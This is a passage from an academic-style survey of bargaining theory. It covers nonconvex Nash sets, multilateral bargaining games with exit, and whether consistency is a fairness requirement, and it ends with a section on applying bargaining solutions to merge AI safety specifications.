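Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, note that researchers increasingly question lotteries and expected utility, the two assumptions behind convexity. Economic problems can also produce non-convex sets directly. Bishop showed in 1960 that two firms with unequal costs can face such a set, and warned against applying Nash's solution to them if one firm cannot pay the other. Some choices about what an AI system must do are also hard to settle by lottery.

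Maximising the product remains consistent without convexity, but more than one outcome can reach the maximum. If two parties can have (2, 1) or (1, 2), or less, but cannot toss a coin to choose between the two, both outcomes give the maximum product of 2.

In this situation Nash's symmetry axiom splits into two requirements, which Xu and Yoshihara distinguish. One is that a rule ignore the parties' names, and the other is that it select only equal payoffs. A rule that meets the first can select both (2, 1) and (1, 2), but a rule that meets the second must select something like (1, 1), which is wasteful because either party could have 2 while the other still had 1. The two requirements coincide in convex problems with a single solution, so Nash did not need to separate them.

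Serrano and Shimomura allow a rule to select several outcomes and characterise what they call the Nash set. In a bargaining problem without coalitions, this set contains every outcome on the frontier at which any two parties could trade one per cent of one party's gain for one per cent of the other's. The Nash solution of a convex problem meets the same condition. Without convexity, the condition can also hold where the product of the parties' gains is only a local maximum, or a local minimum.

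They give the example of two people who must agree on how to divide two dollars. Each values a share x at x up to one dollar, and at 4x − 3 above that, so that the second dollar is worth four times as much as the first. The Nash set contains three pairs of utilities:

(1, 1), (5/2, 5/8) and (5/8, 5/2).

The first is the equal division, whose product of 1 is lower than that of any nearby division. In each of the other two, one person receives $1.375 and the other $0.625, and the product is about 1.56. If the two could toss a coin for both dollars, each would have an expected utility of 5/2, and (5/2, 5/2) would be the Nash solution. Banning lotteries is mathematically inconvenient, and it also leaves at least one person much worse off under each of the three outcomes in the Nash set.

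Nash's proof does not work here. The tangent to the frontier at (5/2, 5/8) is the line u₁ + 4u₂ = 5, but the feasible set contains (0, 5), which is far above that line. No triangle with this edge encloses the set, so we cannot use the independence axiom to carry a triangle's solution over to the set.

Serrano and Shimomura therefore use a stronger axiom, local independence. If a rule selects an outcome in one two-party problem, it must also select it in any other with the same disagreement point whose frontier passes through that outcome with the same slope, whatever the rest of the feasible set looks like. At (5/2, 5/8), this allows the original problem to be replaced with the triangle below the tangent, whose edge runs from (5, 0) to (0, 5/4). Equal treatment and scale invariance require the rule to select the midpoint of that edge, which is (5/2, 5/8).

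Their theorem states that, for smooth problems, the Nash set is the only rule that satisfies bilateral consistency, converse consistency and five conditions on two-party problems: local independence, Pareto optimality, scale invariance, equal treatment when the parties can transfer utility one for one, and the selection of at least one outcome. Consistency ensures that the rule selects only outcomes that satisfy the Nash condition for each pair, and converse consistency ensures that it selects all of them.

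The theorem keeps the Nash condition but loses much of what made Lensberg's result attractive, because it adds consistency to an independence axiom stronger than Nash's own, whereas Lensberg used consistency in place of independence. Serrano and Shimomura show that local independence cannot be dropped by describing a relative of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule that satisfies the other six axioms. This rule selects every efficient outcome at which each pair's payoffs are proportional to the most each party could get in the pair's reduced problem.

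Lensberg's theorem depends on the rule selecting a single outcome, as the pairwise version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule shows. In the earlier problem where three parties share one unit and party 1 can receive at most ½, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and is inconsistent. The pairwise version gives about (0.28, 0.36, 0.36). It is consistent by construction, because it selects only outcomes in which every pair would keep its shares if the rule were applied to that pair with the other parties' shares fixed. By Lensberg's theorem, it cannot select exactly one outcome in every convex problem, so it must sometimes select several or none. A critic of independence who accepts such a rule can therefore have consistency without the Nash solution, even when lotteries are available.

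There is also a dispute about whether the Nash set includes too many outcomes. An earlier proposal by Mamoru Kaneko keeps only the outcomes with the highest product, which excludes the equal division of the two dollars. Serrano and Shimomura object that this violates Nash's symmetry axiom, but the Nash set also fails the strict requirement that a symmetric problem have only equal outcomes, because it contains both unequal divisions as well. Their better argument is that they started from axioms about pairs, not from the aim of maximising anything, and these axioms treat a local minimum of the product like a maximum because the rates of trade are the same at both.

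## Negotiations in which satisfied parties leave, from 1996

An arbiter can impose a consistent division, but parties without an arbiter will reach one only if it is in their own interests. Harsanyi argued informally that they would, describing how a dissatisfied party would challenge one other party. In 1953 Nash proposed a stricter way to check such claims, by modeling the negotiation as a game with definite moves and working out what outcome self-interested parties would reach. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) surveys the research that followed. Some of that research uses consistency to design the negotiation itself, by letting any party that accepts its share take it and leave.

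### Two parties taking turns

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model is the standard model of two-party negotiation. One party proposes a division of a pie of size 1, and the other accepts or refuses. A party that refuses makes the next offer one round later. Both parties are impatient, so utility received a round later is worth only δ times as much, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1.

Rubinstein looked for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each party's plan is the best reply to the other's at every point in the negotiation, even points the plans would never reach. This rules out threats that nobody would carry out. He found that there is only one equilibrium outcome. If utility is proportional to the share, the proposer keeps p and offers δp, because the responder could refuse and become the proposer one round later. The shares add up to 1, so p = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer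 gets 0.526 and the responder 0.474.

For other utility functions, let party i receive xᵢ when it responds and xᵢ + α when it proposes. A responder must be indifferent between accepting and waiting, so

u₁(x₁) = δu₁(x₁ + α) and u₂(x₂) = δu₂(x₂ + α),

where x₁ + x₂ + α is the whole sum. Take the carpenter, with square-root utility, and the painter from the building contract, and give them 60 to divide. With δ = 0.9, they get 17.9 and 42.1 if the painter proposes, and 22.1 and 37.9 if the carpenter does.

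The product of their utilities is the same in both cases, because proposing multiplies either party's utility by 1/δ. The two divisions therefore lie on either side of the Nash solution of 20 and 40. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of proposing disappears and both divisions converge to the Nash solution. With δ = 0.99, they are within about 0.2 of it.

### Three parties with a veto each

The obvious extension to three parties has one of them propose shares for everyone and requires both others to accept. If either refuses, the next party proposes. The prediction no longer holds under this rule, because Avner Shaked showed that if δ is at least ½, any division can be an equilibrium outcome, including one that gives everything to a single party.

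*A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021) sets out the strategies behind this result. Suppose δ = 0.9 and everyone expects party 3 to get the whole pie. Party 1 moves first and is supposed to offer exactly that. Suppose it instead proposes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which would give parties 1 and 2 a share too. Under Shaked's strategies, everyone then expects party 2 to get the whole pie in the next round. That is worth 0.9 to party 2 now, so it refuses 0.4, and party 1 ends up with nothing.

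If party 1 keeps anything for itself, at least one of the others must get less than half and can be rewarded for refusing. The parties accept the new division because any of them who departs from it is punished in the same way.

Carvalho (2015), in *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement*, credits Herrero with a proof for three parties and Haller with extending the result to any discount factor. In Haller's version the responders vote at the same time. Each refuses an unexpected offer because it expects the other to refuse, which would make its own vote irrelevant. Carvalho adds equilibria that delay agreement for any chosen number of rounds, and one in which the parties never agree because every proposer demands everything.

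Theorists often avoid this problem by considering only stationary strategies, which do not depend on earlier offers or the responses to them. Kultti and Vartiainen (2009) proved in *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* that if the frontier of the feasible set is smooth, every stationary equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as the time between offers shrinks.

They also give an example with a frontier that is not smooth. Parties 1 and 2 share one unit of utility, and party 3 can get up to 1 however they divide it. The Nash solution is (½, ½, 1), but the stationary equilibrium they construct approaches (⅓, ⅔, 1) because of the order of turns. Party 2 proposes right after party 1, so it waits one round if it refuses party 1's offer. Party 1 waits two rounds if it refuses party 2's, because party 3's turn comes in between. This outcome is not consistent, because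 if party 3 took its 1 and left, the other two would alternate as equals and each get about ½.

### Letting those who accept leave

In *Multilateral Bargaining*, Krishna and Serrano (1996) still have one party propose shares for everyone, but each responder who accepts makes a separate deal with the proposer and leaves with the agreed share. Those who refuse keep bargaining with the proposer over what remains. Serrano reports that Lensberg's consistency axiom inspired this design.

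To find the equilibrium for a unit pie when utility is proportional to the share, suppose the proposer keeps p and offers x to a particular responder, and that all the other responders accept. If this one refuses, the others leave with their shares, and the refuser and the proposer have p + x to divide. They are now in Rubinstein's game, with the refuser making the next offer. The refuser would get (p + x)/(1 + δ) one round later, so it is indifferent between accepting and refusing if

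x = δ(p + x)/(1 + δ),

which simplifies to x = δp. Every responder therefore gets δ times the proposer's share. With n parties the shares add up to p + (n − 1)δp = 1, so the proposer gets

p = 1/(1 + (n − 1)δ).

With three parties and δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 0.357 and the others get 0.321 each. If δ rises to 0.99, the shares are 0.336, 0.332 and 0.332, and they become equal in the limit as δ approaches 1.

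The proposer cannot gain by offering less. Suppose it offers party 2 only 0.30 and party 3 the usual 0.321. Party 3 accepts and leaves, so 0.679 remains. Party 2 refuses, and in the next round it takes 0.357 and gives the proposer 0.321. Because of the delay, this share is worth only 0.289 to the proposer, which could have had 0.357 at once.

Shaked's punishments fail here because no party can undo another's acceptance. Under the earlier proposal of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), party 3 can accept 0.4 and keep it whatever party 2 does. If party 2 then refuses, it must negotiate with party 1 over the remaining 0.6, which is worth only 0.28 to it, so it does better to accept. The full proof must also deal with several parties refusing at once. It uses induction on the number of parties, since each acceptance leaves a smaller group, and the base case is the two-party negotiation that Rubinstein had already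 solved.

The exit rule also justifies an assumption Harsanyi had to make, that the other parties' payoffs stay fixed. In Krishna and Serrano's game, they stay fixed because the other parties have accepted their shares and left. In equilibrium everyone accepts the first offer, so nobody bargains over a remainder. The two-party game matters only because each responder compares the offer it receives with what it would get in that game.

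The same reasoning works for general utilities. Each party's payoff as a responder must equal δ times its payoff as a proposer, and the same premium α applies to every party. In the building contract, with 100 to divide and δ = 0.9, α is about 4.3. If the painter proposes, the bricklayer gets 38.7, the carpenter 18.3 and the painter 43.0. If the bricklayer accepts and leaves, 61.3 remains, and Rubinstein's equations for the carpenter and the painter give the same α and the same shares. As δ approaches 1, the three shares approach the Nash solution of 40, 20 and 40.

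Reaching this limit requires patient parties, and adding more parties is not enough. In *Bargaining with many players*, Kultti and Vartiainen (2008) hold δ fixed and add copies of the original group, each bringing its own pie. Only one party proposes first, so as the number of parties grows, the first proposer's advantage has a negligible effect on everyone else. But delay still affects some parties more than others. To make up for a ten per cent loss of utility, the painter needs about 11 per cent more money and the carpenter about 23 per cent. If many carpenters and painters bargain together, with 60 for each pair and δ = 0.9, a carpenter gets about 19.3 and a painter 40.7, which differs slightly from the Nash solution.

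### Chains of two-party sessions

In *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, Suh and Wen (2003) divide a negotiation among n parties into n − 1 two-party sessions, each following Rubinstein's procedure. When the two parties in a session agree, one leaves with a share and the other goes on to the next session. They study two versions, which differ in which party leaves. Each has a unique equilibrium that approaches the Nash solution as the parties become patient. Chae and Yang (1994) had obtained a similar result with a proposer who meets the responders one at a time.

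The rule about who leaves is important. With three parties and a unit pie, suppose that whoever accepts an offer in the first session leaves, and the proposer then bargains with party 3. If the first proposer offers x, it keeps (1 − x)/(1 + δ) as the proposer in the second session. The responder could refuse and take over this position a round later, so x must equal δ(1 − x)/(1 + δ). This gives x = δ/(1 + 2δ), which is what a responder gets in Krishna and Serrano's procedure.

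If party 1 instead always leaves after the first session, whoever made the accepted offer, party 2 must share with party 3 whatever it saves by giving party 1 less. Party 2 can therefore expect to keep only about half. Patient parties then end up with about ½, ¼ and ¼, so this apparently minor change to the schedule doubles party 1's share relative to each of the others'.

Parties who understood this would also want to bargain over who leaves. *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining with Endogenous Protocol* (Suh and Wen, 2003) lets them do so. In each session, a party can offer the other a share to leave with, or demand to be the one who leaves. When the parties are patient enough, there are again several equilibrium outcomes, some of them inefficient. Exit leads to a single outcome here only if the terms of exit are fixed beforehand.

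### Private offers and surpluses that do not yet exist

In Krishna and Serrano's procedure, every responder sees the whole proposal. Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, keep the exit rule but show each responder only its own share, and they find multiple equilibrium outcomes. They apply this model to joint and several liability, under which a plaintiff can recover the full damages from any one of several defendants and may settle with each separately.

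Secrecy matters because a party that refuses an offer has to guess how much will remain. With three parties and δ = 0.9, suppose party 2 receives an unexpected offer of 0.30. If it believes that party 3 is leaving with 0.321, refusing is worth 0.321. If it believes that party 3 is leaving with only 0.1, then 0.9 will remain and refusing is worth 0.43. Party 2 cannot tell from the offer which belief is right, and different beliefs can support different agreements. In an earlier model with private offers, Baliga and Serrano (1995), in *Multilateral bargaining with imperfect information*, found a single outcome when the parties are impatient and a large number when they are patient. Krishna and Serrano's procedure comes close to the Nash solution when the parties are patient, so confidential deals may not lead to that solution.

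A party can also leave with its share only if the surplus already exists. Krishna and Serrano had claimed that their analysis applies even if the surplus exists only after everyone agrees. Maurya (2015), in *A Comment on "Multilateral Bargaining"*, shows that it does not. The analysis therefore does not cover a firm that must settle with several unions or a developer who needs every plot of land on a site. It would not cover the building contract either if the client paid nothing until the house was finished.

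### How much a bargaining game can prove

A different game, designed by Hervé Moulin (1984), leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for any number of parties. In the two-party version, each party bids a number between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder makes a proposal. If the other party refuses, it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer with a probability equal to the winning bid; otherwise both get nothing. A party that wins with a bid of 0.6 must therefore offer the other party at least 60 per cent of its maximum. A party that would rather not give up that much can bid slightly less, lose, and collect that fraction of its own maximum instead. In equilibrium, winning and losing are equally good, and both parties get the same fraction of their maximums.

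Serrano compares the two kinds of game in a case close to the dispute over independence. Two parties split a dollar, but anything beyond 50 cents is worth almost nothing to party 2. Patient parties split the dollar about equally in Rubinstein's game, while party 1 gets about 67 cents in Moulin's. The results differ because the parties face different threats. In Moulin's game a refusal can put one party in a position to claim everything, so the maximum payoffs matter. In Rubinstein's game patient parties consider only offers close to the final agreement, so party 1's better maximum gives it no advantage.

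Serrano is therefore reluctant to call such games foundations for a solution. He points out that a trivial game can produce any solution. If everyone names the payoffs that the solution prescribes, they receive them, and otherwise they all get a bad outcome. A bargaining game supports a solution only to the extent that real parties might negotiate under its rules. Krishna and Serrano use much more natural rules, but they took the idea of exit from the consistency axiom, so their result is not entirely independent evidence for the axiom.

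Experiments on related procedures suggest that the veto causes practical trouble as well. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had groups bargain under majority rule or unanimity, with delay costly in both. Under unanimity, individuals were more likely to refuse offers, and groups lost more to delay. Exit is meant to solve this problem, but the experiment did not test how well it does so, since nobody could leave with a share.

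*Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* bears on a different assumption, that responders decide separately. Two subjects could bargain with a third either separately or as a joint venture. In theory they should have bargained separately, because only one of them stood to gain from joining forces. Many formed the joint venture anyway, which reduced the third party's payoff without significantly changing their own. If responders in an exit procedure did the same, the proposer could no longer count on facing only one responder who refused.

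## Whether consistency is a requirement of fairness, 1982 to 2012

A consistent division is not fair merely because self-interested parties can reach it through an exit procedure, so an arbiter needs another reason to insist on consistency. Some economists treat the axiom as part of what fairness means, while others value it because consistent agreements are easier to carry out. This disagreement affects how well Lensberg's theorem supports the Nash solution as a fair rule, because if consistency is only a convenience, an arbiter should set it aside when it conflicts with a claim of justice.

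### Is every part of a fair division fair?

The boldest claim came from work on allocating parliamentary seats. In *The Theory of Apportionment*, Balinski and Young (1980) called it an inherent principle of fair division that every part of a fair division should be fair. They meant this to cover inheritances, taxes and airport capacity as well as seats. For apportionment, they expressed the principle as their uniformity axiom, which they considered central because each state will inevitably compare its representation with that of every other.

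They illustrate the principle with an inheritance, saying that after a fair division no group of heirs should want to trade among themselves. But this is an argument for efficiency, not consistency. If some heirs could all gain from a trade, the division was wasteful. A division that leaves no such trades can still be very unfair, as when the eldest child inherits everything and the others have nothing to trade. The comparison between states is a better argument, because a state can have a complaint against its neighbour even when no seat is wasted.

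Such comparisons need a standard, however, and consistency does not provide one. In one of Balinski and Young's examples, six states with populations of 27,744, 25,178, 19,951, 14,610, 9,225 and 3,292 share 36 seats. Five traditional methods divide each population by a common number and differ only in how they round the result. All five satisfy Balinski and Young's version of consistency. They all give the states at least 10, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 seats, respectively, but each gives the one remaining seat to a different state. Jefferson's method, which rounds down, gives it to the largest state, and Adams's, which rounds up, gives it to the smallest.

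The largest and smallest states together hold 12 seats, and their exact shares are about 10.7 and 1.3. Jefferson's method gives them 11 and 1, and does the same when it divides 12 seats between these two states alone. Adams's method gives them 10 and 2 in both cases. Both methods are therefore consistent, but each will seem unfair to at least one of the two states. Balinski and Young instead chose between the methods by their bias between large and small states, and concluded that only Webster's method, which rounds to the nearest whole number, was unbiased.

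Consistency does exclude one recognisable injustice. Under some apportionment methods, a state can lose a seat merely because the parliament grows. Balinski and Young proved that a consistent method never has to cause such a loss, provided that it ignores the states' names and gives states of equal population numbers of seats that differ by at most one. They remark that the axiom seems innocuous but has surprisingly strong implications.

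### Agreements carried out in stages

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2010), in *A common ground for resource and welfare egalitarianism*, describe consistency as "mostly an operational (rather than ethical) axiom" and interpret it as a kind of stability. They study how to divide wealth among people who differ in how well they turn it into something valuable, such as years of life. One of their rules divides the wealth equally, and another makes the outcomes as equal as possible.

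Suppose three patients share 12 units of health care. The first gains one year of life per unit, and the other two gain two years per unit. A rule that equalizes units gives each patient 4. A rule that equalizes years gained gives them 6, 3 and 3 units, so that each gains six years. If the third patient leaves with the agreed share, the equal-units rule divides the remaining 8 units into 4 and 4, and the equal-years rule divides the remaining 9 into 6 and 3. Both rules are consistent, although they rest on opposing views about what people should have equally.

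This neutrality fits the operational reading but does not prove it, because both rules also treat identical patients identically, and few people would call that requirement merely operational.

A common version of the operational reading is that consistency makes an agreement robust when the parties carry it out in stages. In the building contract, an arbiter with a consistent rule will not reverse the award after the bricklayer has left. But the arbiter could also protect the painter by enforcing the signed contract, whatever rule produced it. Consistency is needed only if the arbiter, or a successor, ignores the contract and treats the remaining money as a new problem. It is useful where contracts are hard to enforce. If the award were reversed, though, the painter would complain that the arbiter had broken a promise, and this complaint would be just as strong if the original shares had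 been unfair.

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer consider another kind of agreement in stages, in which a group divides its wealth and then discovers more. Their composition axiom requires that dividing the extra wealth separately give the same final shares as dividing the whole amount at once. They note that it resembles Ehud Kalai's step-by-step negotiations axiom for bargaining, which takes the outcome of a smaller problem as the disagreement point for a larger one and leads to the egalitarian solution.

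The Nash solution does not have this kind of robustness. When the carpenter and the painter divide 60, with the utilities assumed earlier, Nash's rule gives them 20 and 40. If the client instead pays in two instalments of 30, the rule divides the first into 10 and 20. If these payments then become the disagreement point for the second instalment, the carpenter ends up with about 23.6 in total and the painter with 36.4. Under Nash's rule, the shares do not depend on the order in which the parties leave, but they can depend on whether the money arrives all at once or in instalments. Robustness is therefore a reason to adopt the Nash solution only if departures matter more than instalments to the person choosing the rule.

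### Decisions left to local bodies

Lensberg argued that consistency is also necessary for leaving public decisions to separate organisations that each serve their own clients. Under an inconsistent standard, an airline might want to change shares that the government considers fair. This could happen without any selfishness, because the airline would be applying the government's own standard to its clients.

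The government could avoid this conflict even with an inconsistent standard, by calculating everyone's share centrally and telling the airline what each passenger should get. But the airline would then be following orders and no longer judging what was fair. Local bodies can make that judgement with information about their own clients alone only if the standard is consistent. This advantage of consistency is mainly administrative, and a passenger who received a fair share from the central calculation would have little reason to complain about the method.

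Lensberg also offers a more direct fairness reading, close to Balinski and Young's, that nobody should call a compromise fair for a group if it is unfair for some of its members. Few would disagree with this general statement, but the axiom is more specific. It assumes that one can judge what is fair for those members by applying the same rule to them alone, with everyone else's payoff fixed. Someone who thinks that a fair share depends on the whole group's opportunities can accept the general statement and reject the axiom.

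### Thomson's argument from solidarity

Thomson (2012), in *On the Axiomatics of Resource Allocation*, disputed the existing fairness and operational interpretations of consistency, though he found a sense in which each kind can be defended. He based his own fairness interpretation on solidarity, the idea that when circumstances change and none of the people affected is responsible, they should all gain or all lose. He argued that consistency results from adding some efficiency to a form of solidarity.

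Suppose a rule gives a group the payoffs x, and some members leave with their payoffs. Applying the rule again to the reduced problem gives the remaining parties payoffs y. Solidarity requires that either none of them do worse under y than under x, or none of them do better.

In the first case, if at least one party does better under y, then x was wasteful. The departed parties still have their payoffs from x, so the whole group could have chosen y for the remaining parties and x for the others, which would have been better for someone and worse for nobody. In the second case, if at least one party does worse under y, then y is wasteful, because the remaining parties could have kept their payoffs from x. An efficient rule allows neither, so nobody's payoff can change, and the rule must be consistent.

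Conversely, consistency implies this form of solidarity, because if nobody's payoff changes, nobody gains at another's expense. The two conditions are therefore equivalent for efficient rules, but they can differ for wasteful ones. In an earlier example, the egalitarian rule violated consistency but not solidarity, because it raised the payoffs of both remaining parties from 1 to 2.

According to Thomson, the problem with an efficient but inconsistent rule is that, after some departures, one remaining party gains at another's expense, although neither has done anything to deserve the change. This can happen under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Balinski and Young assert only that the parts of a fair division must be fair, whereas Thomson uses solidarity to identify who would have a complaint if they were not.

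Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's own theorem makes it harder to call consistency merely operational. They too assume solidarity, in a broader form that covers simultaneous changes in the group and in its wealth. They note that this axiom is equivalent to consistency combined with resource monotonicity, which requires everyone to share in a gain or loss of wealth. In their model, if some people leave with their shares, the total for the others stays the same, so the others cannot all gain or all lose, and solidarity therefore requires each of them to keep the same share. Anyone who accepts their solidarity axiom on ethical grounds has thus accepted consistency on the same grounds.

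### Solidarity before and after the agreement

Thomson's version of solidarity applies only after the group has used the rule and the departing parties have received their payoffs. The Nash solution can violate solidarity if a party withdraws before then and takes nothing. Suppose three parties face the limits

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.

Parties 2 and 3 compete for the same resource, so party 3's presence mainly hurts party 2. The Nash solution gives the three parties about 1.58, 0.42 and 0.58. If party 3 leaves with 0.58, the other two keep their payoffs, as consistency requires. But if party 3 withdraws before the division, the Nash solution gives parties 1 and 2 a payoff of 1 each, so party 2 gains and party 1 loses more than a third of its payoff.

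This second situation is the reverse of the arrivals in Thomson's 1983 theorem, which singled out the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Solidarity before the agreement therefore supports the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, while solidarity after it supports Nash's. The egalitarian rule satisfies both forms, because equal payoffs can only rise or fall together, but it relies on comparing the parties' gains.

A supporter of the Nash solution thus needs a reason to care more about departures after the agreement. One possible reason is that the remaining parties have by then accepted definite shares and may have made plans that depend on them. This is sensible, but it comes from respect for agreements and not from solidarity alone.

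### Dictators, lost hopes and smoke

Some dictatorial rules are consistent. Suppose the eldest party takes as much as possible, then the second eldest takes as much as possible of what remains, and so on. This rule is efficient, and it gives the remaining parties the same payoffs whoever leaves, so it also satisfies Thomson's form of solidarity. Consistency is therefore not sufficient for fairness. Its defenders can reply that they need it only as one necessary condition among several, and that anonymity excludes this rule. Efficiency also fails to exclude the rule, yet people do not usually reject efficiency for that reason. But the reply limits Balinski and Young's principle, because if the original division is unfair, consistency preserves the unfairness in its parts.

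Another objection, also raised in the dispute over independence, is that when one party leaves, the most that one remaining party could get can fall while the most that another could get stays the same. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, this is a reason to adjust their shares.

One can answer that the first party gave up its hope of the larger amount when it signed the agreement, and that the departure only carries out what everyone accepted. This is a persuasive argument against reopening the contract, but a less persuasive one against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule itself. A supporter of that rule could keep measuring each party's hopes by the original problem and leave the shares alone, much as Peters, Tijs and Zarzuelo do with their altered reduced problem. The two sides then agree that the shares should stand, and disagree only about whether an arbiter should be able to justify them without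 knowing how the remaining problem arose.

The third difficulty is that a party can affect others simply by being present. Suppose a bakery, a printer and a foundry share a building and a joint profit of 100, and the foundry's smoke costs the bakery 10. Each firm values profit at a constant rate, so the Nash solution divides the net gain of 90 equally, paying 40 to the bakery and 30 to each of the others. If the foundry then takes its 30 and closes, the smoke stops, and the Nash solution divides the remaining 70 equally. The bakery's payment falls from 40 to 35 and the printer's rises from 30 to 35.

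This doesn't violate consistency, because the two firms are not facing the reduced problem. In the reduced problem, the foundry's payoff is fixed at 30, but the foundry and its smoke are still there. The remaining 70 is then worth only 60 to the other two, and the rule pays them 40 and 30 as before. "Leaving" in the axiom can therefore only mean that a party's payoff is fixed, not that the party is gone.

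Read that way, the axiom is coherent, but it applies to fewer real departures than one would expect from the stories about it. Solidarity still applies when the foundry actually closes, and the Nash solution satisfies it here, since both remaining firms have a net gain of 35 instead of 30. But solidarity does not imply that their gains stay the same, because the departure has created something new to share. Lensberg's local bodies face the same problem. An electricity company whose smoke drifts over a university cannot treat the students' payoffs as fixed when it chooses among its options, so it needs information about more than its own clients.

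## Bargaining as a way to merge AI specifications, 2023 to 2026

One AI system can affect many people and organisations, who may disagree about what it should be allowed to do. Because they share the system, they need a single set of requirements for it. Several researchers have used bargaining theory for such problems. They usually choose the Nash solution, but seldom because it satisfies the consistency axiom.

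### A verifier needs a specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a family of methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Each method uses three components alongside the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the AI against the specification, assuming the world model is right, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

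A policy π is the rule the AI uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. A specification is a function ψ that gives each pair of a policy π and a world model m a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates this score, and the system passes if the result lies in a permissible range. For example, the score might be the probability that nobody is injured, with 0.999 as the lowest permissible value.

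The definition allows a single specification, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, mainly because concepts such as harm are hard to express exactly and engineers may want to hedge between several attempts. Such a distribution describes uncertainty about the right specification, and it is less suited to a conflict between people who each know what they want. If engineers average the scores of two rival specifications, they are taking a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and whoever sets the probabilities decides how much each party counts.

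For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rulebook that ranks some rules above others. This works when all the parties accept the ranking, but not when each puts its own rule first.

They write that the specification should express society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine. They do not say who should take part, or how to combine the participants' views if they still disagree after deliberating. Their proposal is more useful once the parties have agreed. Parties who distrust one another can all check the same proof, much as the parties to nuclear treaties check one another's activities. Nash's theory assumes that bargains are binding, and verification can help to make them so.

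### ARIA's search for bargaining solutions

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is spending £59 million on a programme to develop this approach. In its October 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA offered £3.4 million for research on the social side. Among other things, it asked which bargaining solutions could best handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals and risk tolerance.

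One suggested project was to combine reach-avoid specifications, which name the states a system must reach and those it must avoid on the way. For example, a hospital robot might have to reach a ward without entering an operating theatre. The combined specification would score the system's whole course of behaviour. Another was to use machine learning to explore the Pareto frontier and find a policy that carries out the bargaining solution.

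ARIA chose six teams for this part of the programme. ARIA funding also supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which studies collective consent using social choice, the theory of voting and other collective decisions.

The programme has since changed direction. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities anyway. Ammann, the programme's new director, adds in her May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that a timely international agreement to run powerful AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof. By December 2026, ARIA was also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

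Ammann still wants bargaining solutions for combining preferences about risk and specifications, including when information about those preferences is incomplete. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications as AI does more of the proving. However, the cybersecurity projects may not test bargaining methods much, since most users of a piece of software agree that it should be secure.

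### Treutlein's argument for the Nash solution

The clearest argument from consistency comes from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which addresses a different problem. Treutlein considers parties in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate but reason in similar ways. If one of them helps advance the others' goals, this is evidence that the others are doing the same. They can all gain this way, but only if they settle on the same compromise.

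In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total amount that the two spend on her goals. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns in each place, where z units add √(2z) to his utility. At the disagreement point, both spend everything on their own goals, so Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob 3.85.

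An earlier proposal by Oesterheld was to rescale everyone's utility to have the same variance and then maximise the sum. Treutlein objects that this can leave a party worse off than no compromise at all. Suppose party 1 can act selfishly or generously, while party 2 can act selfishly or choose a harmful action that leaves both of them worse off:

| Actions | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 0 | 0 |
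| Party 1 generous, party 2 selfish | −1 | 3 |
| Party 1 selfish, party 2 harmful | −3 | −1 |
| Party 1 generous, party 2 harmful | −4 | 2 |

If all four outcomes are equally likely, both utilities already have the same variance, so rescaling does not affect the comparison. The sum is highest when party 1 is generous and party 2 is selfish, but party 1 then gets 1 less than if both were selfish, so it has no reason to take part. A bargaining solution avoids this result because it starts from the disagreement point.

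Treutlein also proves that if the parties' options have smooth frontiers and their contributions are additive, the parties must all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities to reach a Pareto optimal outcome. A bargaining solution therefore still leads to a weighted sum, but the weights follow from the outcome instead of being chosen in advance.

He accepts Pareto optimality, scale invariance and anonymity, which many solutions satisfy, and then uses Lensberg's consistency axiom to select Nash's. But he also finds independence of irrelevant alternatives appealing and notes that it could replace consistency, so his case for the Nash solution does not depend on Lensberg's axiom.

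Part of Treutlein's case does not carry over to AI specifications. His parties rely on axioms to reach the same solution separately, whereas a hospital and a factory that share an AI system can talk to each other. He also has a reservation that matters more for AI, which is that the anonymity axiom does not account for how much each party contributes. A company that pays for a system therefore has no greater claim than one that only uses it.

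### Models that simulate a bargain

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems make decisions by approximating the agreement that the people affected would reach under ideal conditions. They suggest measuring an arrangement's mutual benefit by the Nash product of everyone's gains over a non-cooperative baseline. They cite Nash for this choice and do not appeal to the consistency axiom.

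Finding the ideal agreement can take too much time and computation, so the AI may use a shortcut, such as following an established rule. It should choose the method that maximizes the expected Nash product minus a penalty for the time and computation it uses.

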